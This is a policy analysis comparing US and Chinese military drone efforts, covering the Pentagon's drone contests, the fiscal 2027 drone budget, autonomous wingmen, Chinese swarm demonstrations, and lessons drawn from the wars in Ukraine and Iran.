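The drones in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program are improving quickly. In the program's first contest, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometers. In the second, about six months later, all eleven models that the military tested at long range reached 15 kilometers, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon had planned to jam satellite navigation and radio links during the second contest and to have a counter-drone task force try to bring the drones down.

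Metz said the first drones would go to about 17 units, which would use up most of them in training within months. He said proper training would take hundreds of thousands of drones a year. So even if the program meets its goal of 200,000 drones, that would cover about a year of training and leave few for a war.

These drones are also poorly suited to a war in the Pacific, the conflict that most worries the Pentagon. Metz acknowledged that the distances there rule out FPV drones for many missions. China would have a similar difficulty with its short-range drones in an invasion of Taiwan, since the strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, but PLA troops could bring them ashore.

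### The 2027 budget

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes about $75 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). DAWG would get $54.6 billion of this, up from $225.9 million the year before. That is about a third of what the Long Term Strategy Group estimates the PLA spent on all its equipment in 2024.

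The increase is less dramatic than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines spending on uncrewed systems from across the department, including purchases, training and maintenance, so part of the growth is a change in bookkeeping. Other officials described the funding as research and development money, which the Pentagon can use to buy some equipment but usually not in large quantities.

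Congress may also never approve most of the money. Only $1 billion of DAWG's request is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depends on a special budget bill, called a reconciliation bill, which Breaking Defense thought unlikely to pass because of the midterm elections. In early December Trump was still urging Congress to approve the request. If Congress approved only the regular part, DAWG's budget would still more than quadruple, but it would be far below the $54.6 billion requested.

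### Autonomous wingmen

Both countries are developing jet drones to fly beside piloted fighters and take on some of the danger. The PLA displayed several at its September 2025 parade. The US Air Force calls its version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in August and October 2025, respectively. In September 2026 DefenseScoop reported that the head of US air forces in Europe had given examples of how such aircraft could be used there. Such planning comes before routine use, and even less is publicly known about what Chinese squadrons are doing.

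The United States and China may be closer in uncrewed wingmen than in small drones, because wingmen are harder to build from commercial parts. Wingmen also need more capable software to keep formation with a human pilot, follow changing instructions and decide what to do if they lose contact. American experience with advanced fighters and China's speed in building new aircraft could both matter, but the public evidence isn't good enough to say which matters more.

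### Does China lead in swarms?

Chen Yi-fan, who teaches international relations at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told C4ISRNET that the PLA "has taken the lead over the U.S. military" in AI for drone swarms. He pointed to drone carriers, which he said were already in service. His claim covers only drone swarms, and other analysts in the same article doubted that China could soon match the United States in military AI as a whole.

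China has publicly shown more uncrewed systems than the United States. In January 2026 a PLA institution tested a swarm in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones, according to footage on state television. In March state television demonstrated Atlas, a system with a drone-launching vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. An earlier military parade included uncrewed ground vehicles, among them four-legged "robotic wolves" in a photograph published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm world record* (Hively, 2026) reports that a Chinese team set the record in November with 116 underwater drones.

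Most of this is evidence of experiments. The underwater record was a performance, which drones can carry out by following paths planned in advance. The January test is more interesting, but "supervised" could mean either that the drones chose their own targets or that the soldier watched them fly a fixed route. If a soldier took ten seconds to approve each of 200 attacks, the approvals would take 33 minutes, longer than many small drones can stay in the air. In a real attack, the soldier would have to approve targets in groups or leave the choice to the drones. C4ISRNET's account of the test mentions no jamming or enemy fire, which make swarms difficult.

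China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned company that won the most AI awards from the PLA in CSET's count, has made a similar point. One of its institutes wrote in September that people are easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, but that a swarm should be judged on qualities such as survivability and decision-making. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, summarizes the article. The institute said that China was speeding up its move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment. CETC sells swarms and has reason to overstate progress, so its description of the move as still under way suggests that systematic deployment is not yet complete.

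The American record on swarms is weak too. Replicator's trouble with command software suggests that in 2025 the Pentagon could not reliably do what Atlas is supposed to do. One of the seven leading projects in the January 2026 strategy, Swarm Forge, is devoted to swarms, and DAWG is testing software to coordinate autonomous systems, but neither has published results that outsiders could compare with the Chinese tests.

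Chen may well be right that the PLA is ahead in testing swarms and building equipment to launch them, but the evidence doesn't show that ordinary PLA units have swarms they can use in a war. The carriers he mentioned could be the best evidence that they do, but it isn't known how many there are, which units operate them or what their drones can do without instructions.

### Numbers and autonomy

A military can have many drones with little autonomy, as Ukraine does, or a few very autonomous ones. Numbers and autonomy can partly substitute for each other. As a hypothetical example, if jamming and other defenses let only 10 percent of remotely piloted drones hit their targets, a force would need 10,000 drones to score 1,000 hits. If software for the last few seconds of flight raised the rate to 40 percent, it would need only 2,500. The Pentagon hopes AI can make up for smaller factories in this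 way. West told senators that the plan was to add autonomy by the second or third contest because the United States has the best AI scientists in the world.

The hope depends on Chinese drones staying less autonomous. There is no obvious reason they would, since the software needs so little computing power and China has many computer vision companies. The PLA's weakness is more likely to be data. Its researchers have complained that they lack good pictures of foreign weapons, and a drone that mistakes a freighter for a destroyer is wasted no matter how many others follow it.

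A drone's autonomy is also harder to observe than the drone itself. Satellites can photograph launch vehicles, and analysts can count aircraft in a parade, but a drone that recognizes its own targets looks the same as one that needs a pilot. Outsiders will therefore probably learn how many drones China has long before they learn what the software can do. This is also true to some extent of the United States, where the Pentagon classifies its goals for longer-range drones.

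### Lessons from Ukraine and Iran

The US military first used one-way attack drones in combat in the 2026 war with Iran. The drone, called LUCAS, is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. Senator Jack Reed said that American forces had launched hundreds of one-way attack drones in the first days. The war showed that the US military can adopt a cheap enemy design. *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), says the war also used up large stocks of expensive missiles that would take years to replace. One co-author is Michael Horowitz, whose theory explains failures to adopt new technology more by organization than by the technology itself. The report concludes that the United States can't build enough advanced weapons within two years to defeat an attack on Taiwan, and should buy cheap drones and missiles in bulk even if their quality is somewhat lower.

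They also point out that electronic warfare may make GPS-guided bombs, the one cheap weapon the United States has in abundance, hard to use near Taiwan. So navigation without satellites, one of the simplest uses of AI in a drone, could matter more against China than it did against Iran.

The US military has learned from Ukraine less consistently. The Pentagon invited Ukrainian drone makers to its contests, and a US-based company linked to one of them was among the three that finished their first deliveries. But West had last visited Ukraine in 2018 and Metz had never been. Shaheen said American officers in Eastern Europe had told her that no US personnel were there to learn from the drone war. She also said that Ukrainians revise their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon's contests are six months apart. Responding to the same concern, Metz said software could change much faster than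 airframes, and that some companies retrained their models every week or even every night.

China's effort to learn from the war in Ukraine is the most systematic of any outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), but it has limits because China isn't fighting. PLA analysts can study how a jammer defeated a drone, and Chinese manufacturers can probably infer which parts fail from what their customers reorder, but neither gives PLA platoons practice at flying drones under fire.

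Buying drones is also easier than building units around them. Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, told senators that the advantage goes to the side that organizes itself to use the technology. He cited Rubicon, a unit Russia built outside its normal command structure to hunt valuable targets with drones. The American services have only begun to set up the schools and write the doctrine they will need for tens of thousands of drones. The PLA can order a new kind of unit more easily, but if it trains that unit in scripted exercises, its pilots may not learn how jamming affects their drones until a war starts.
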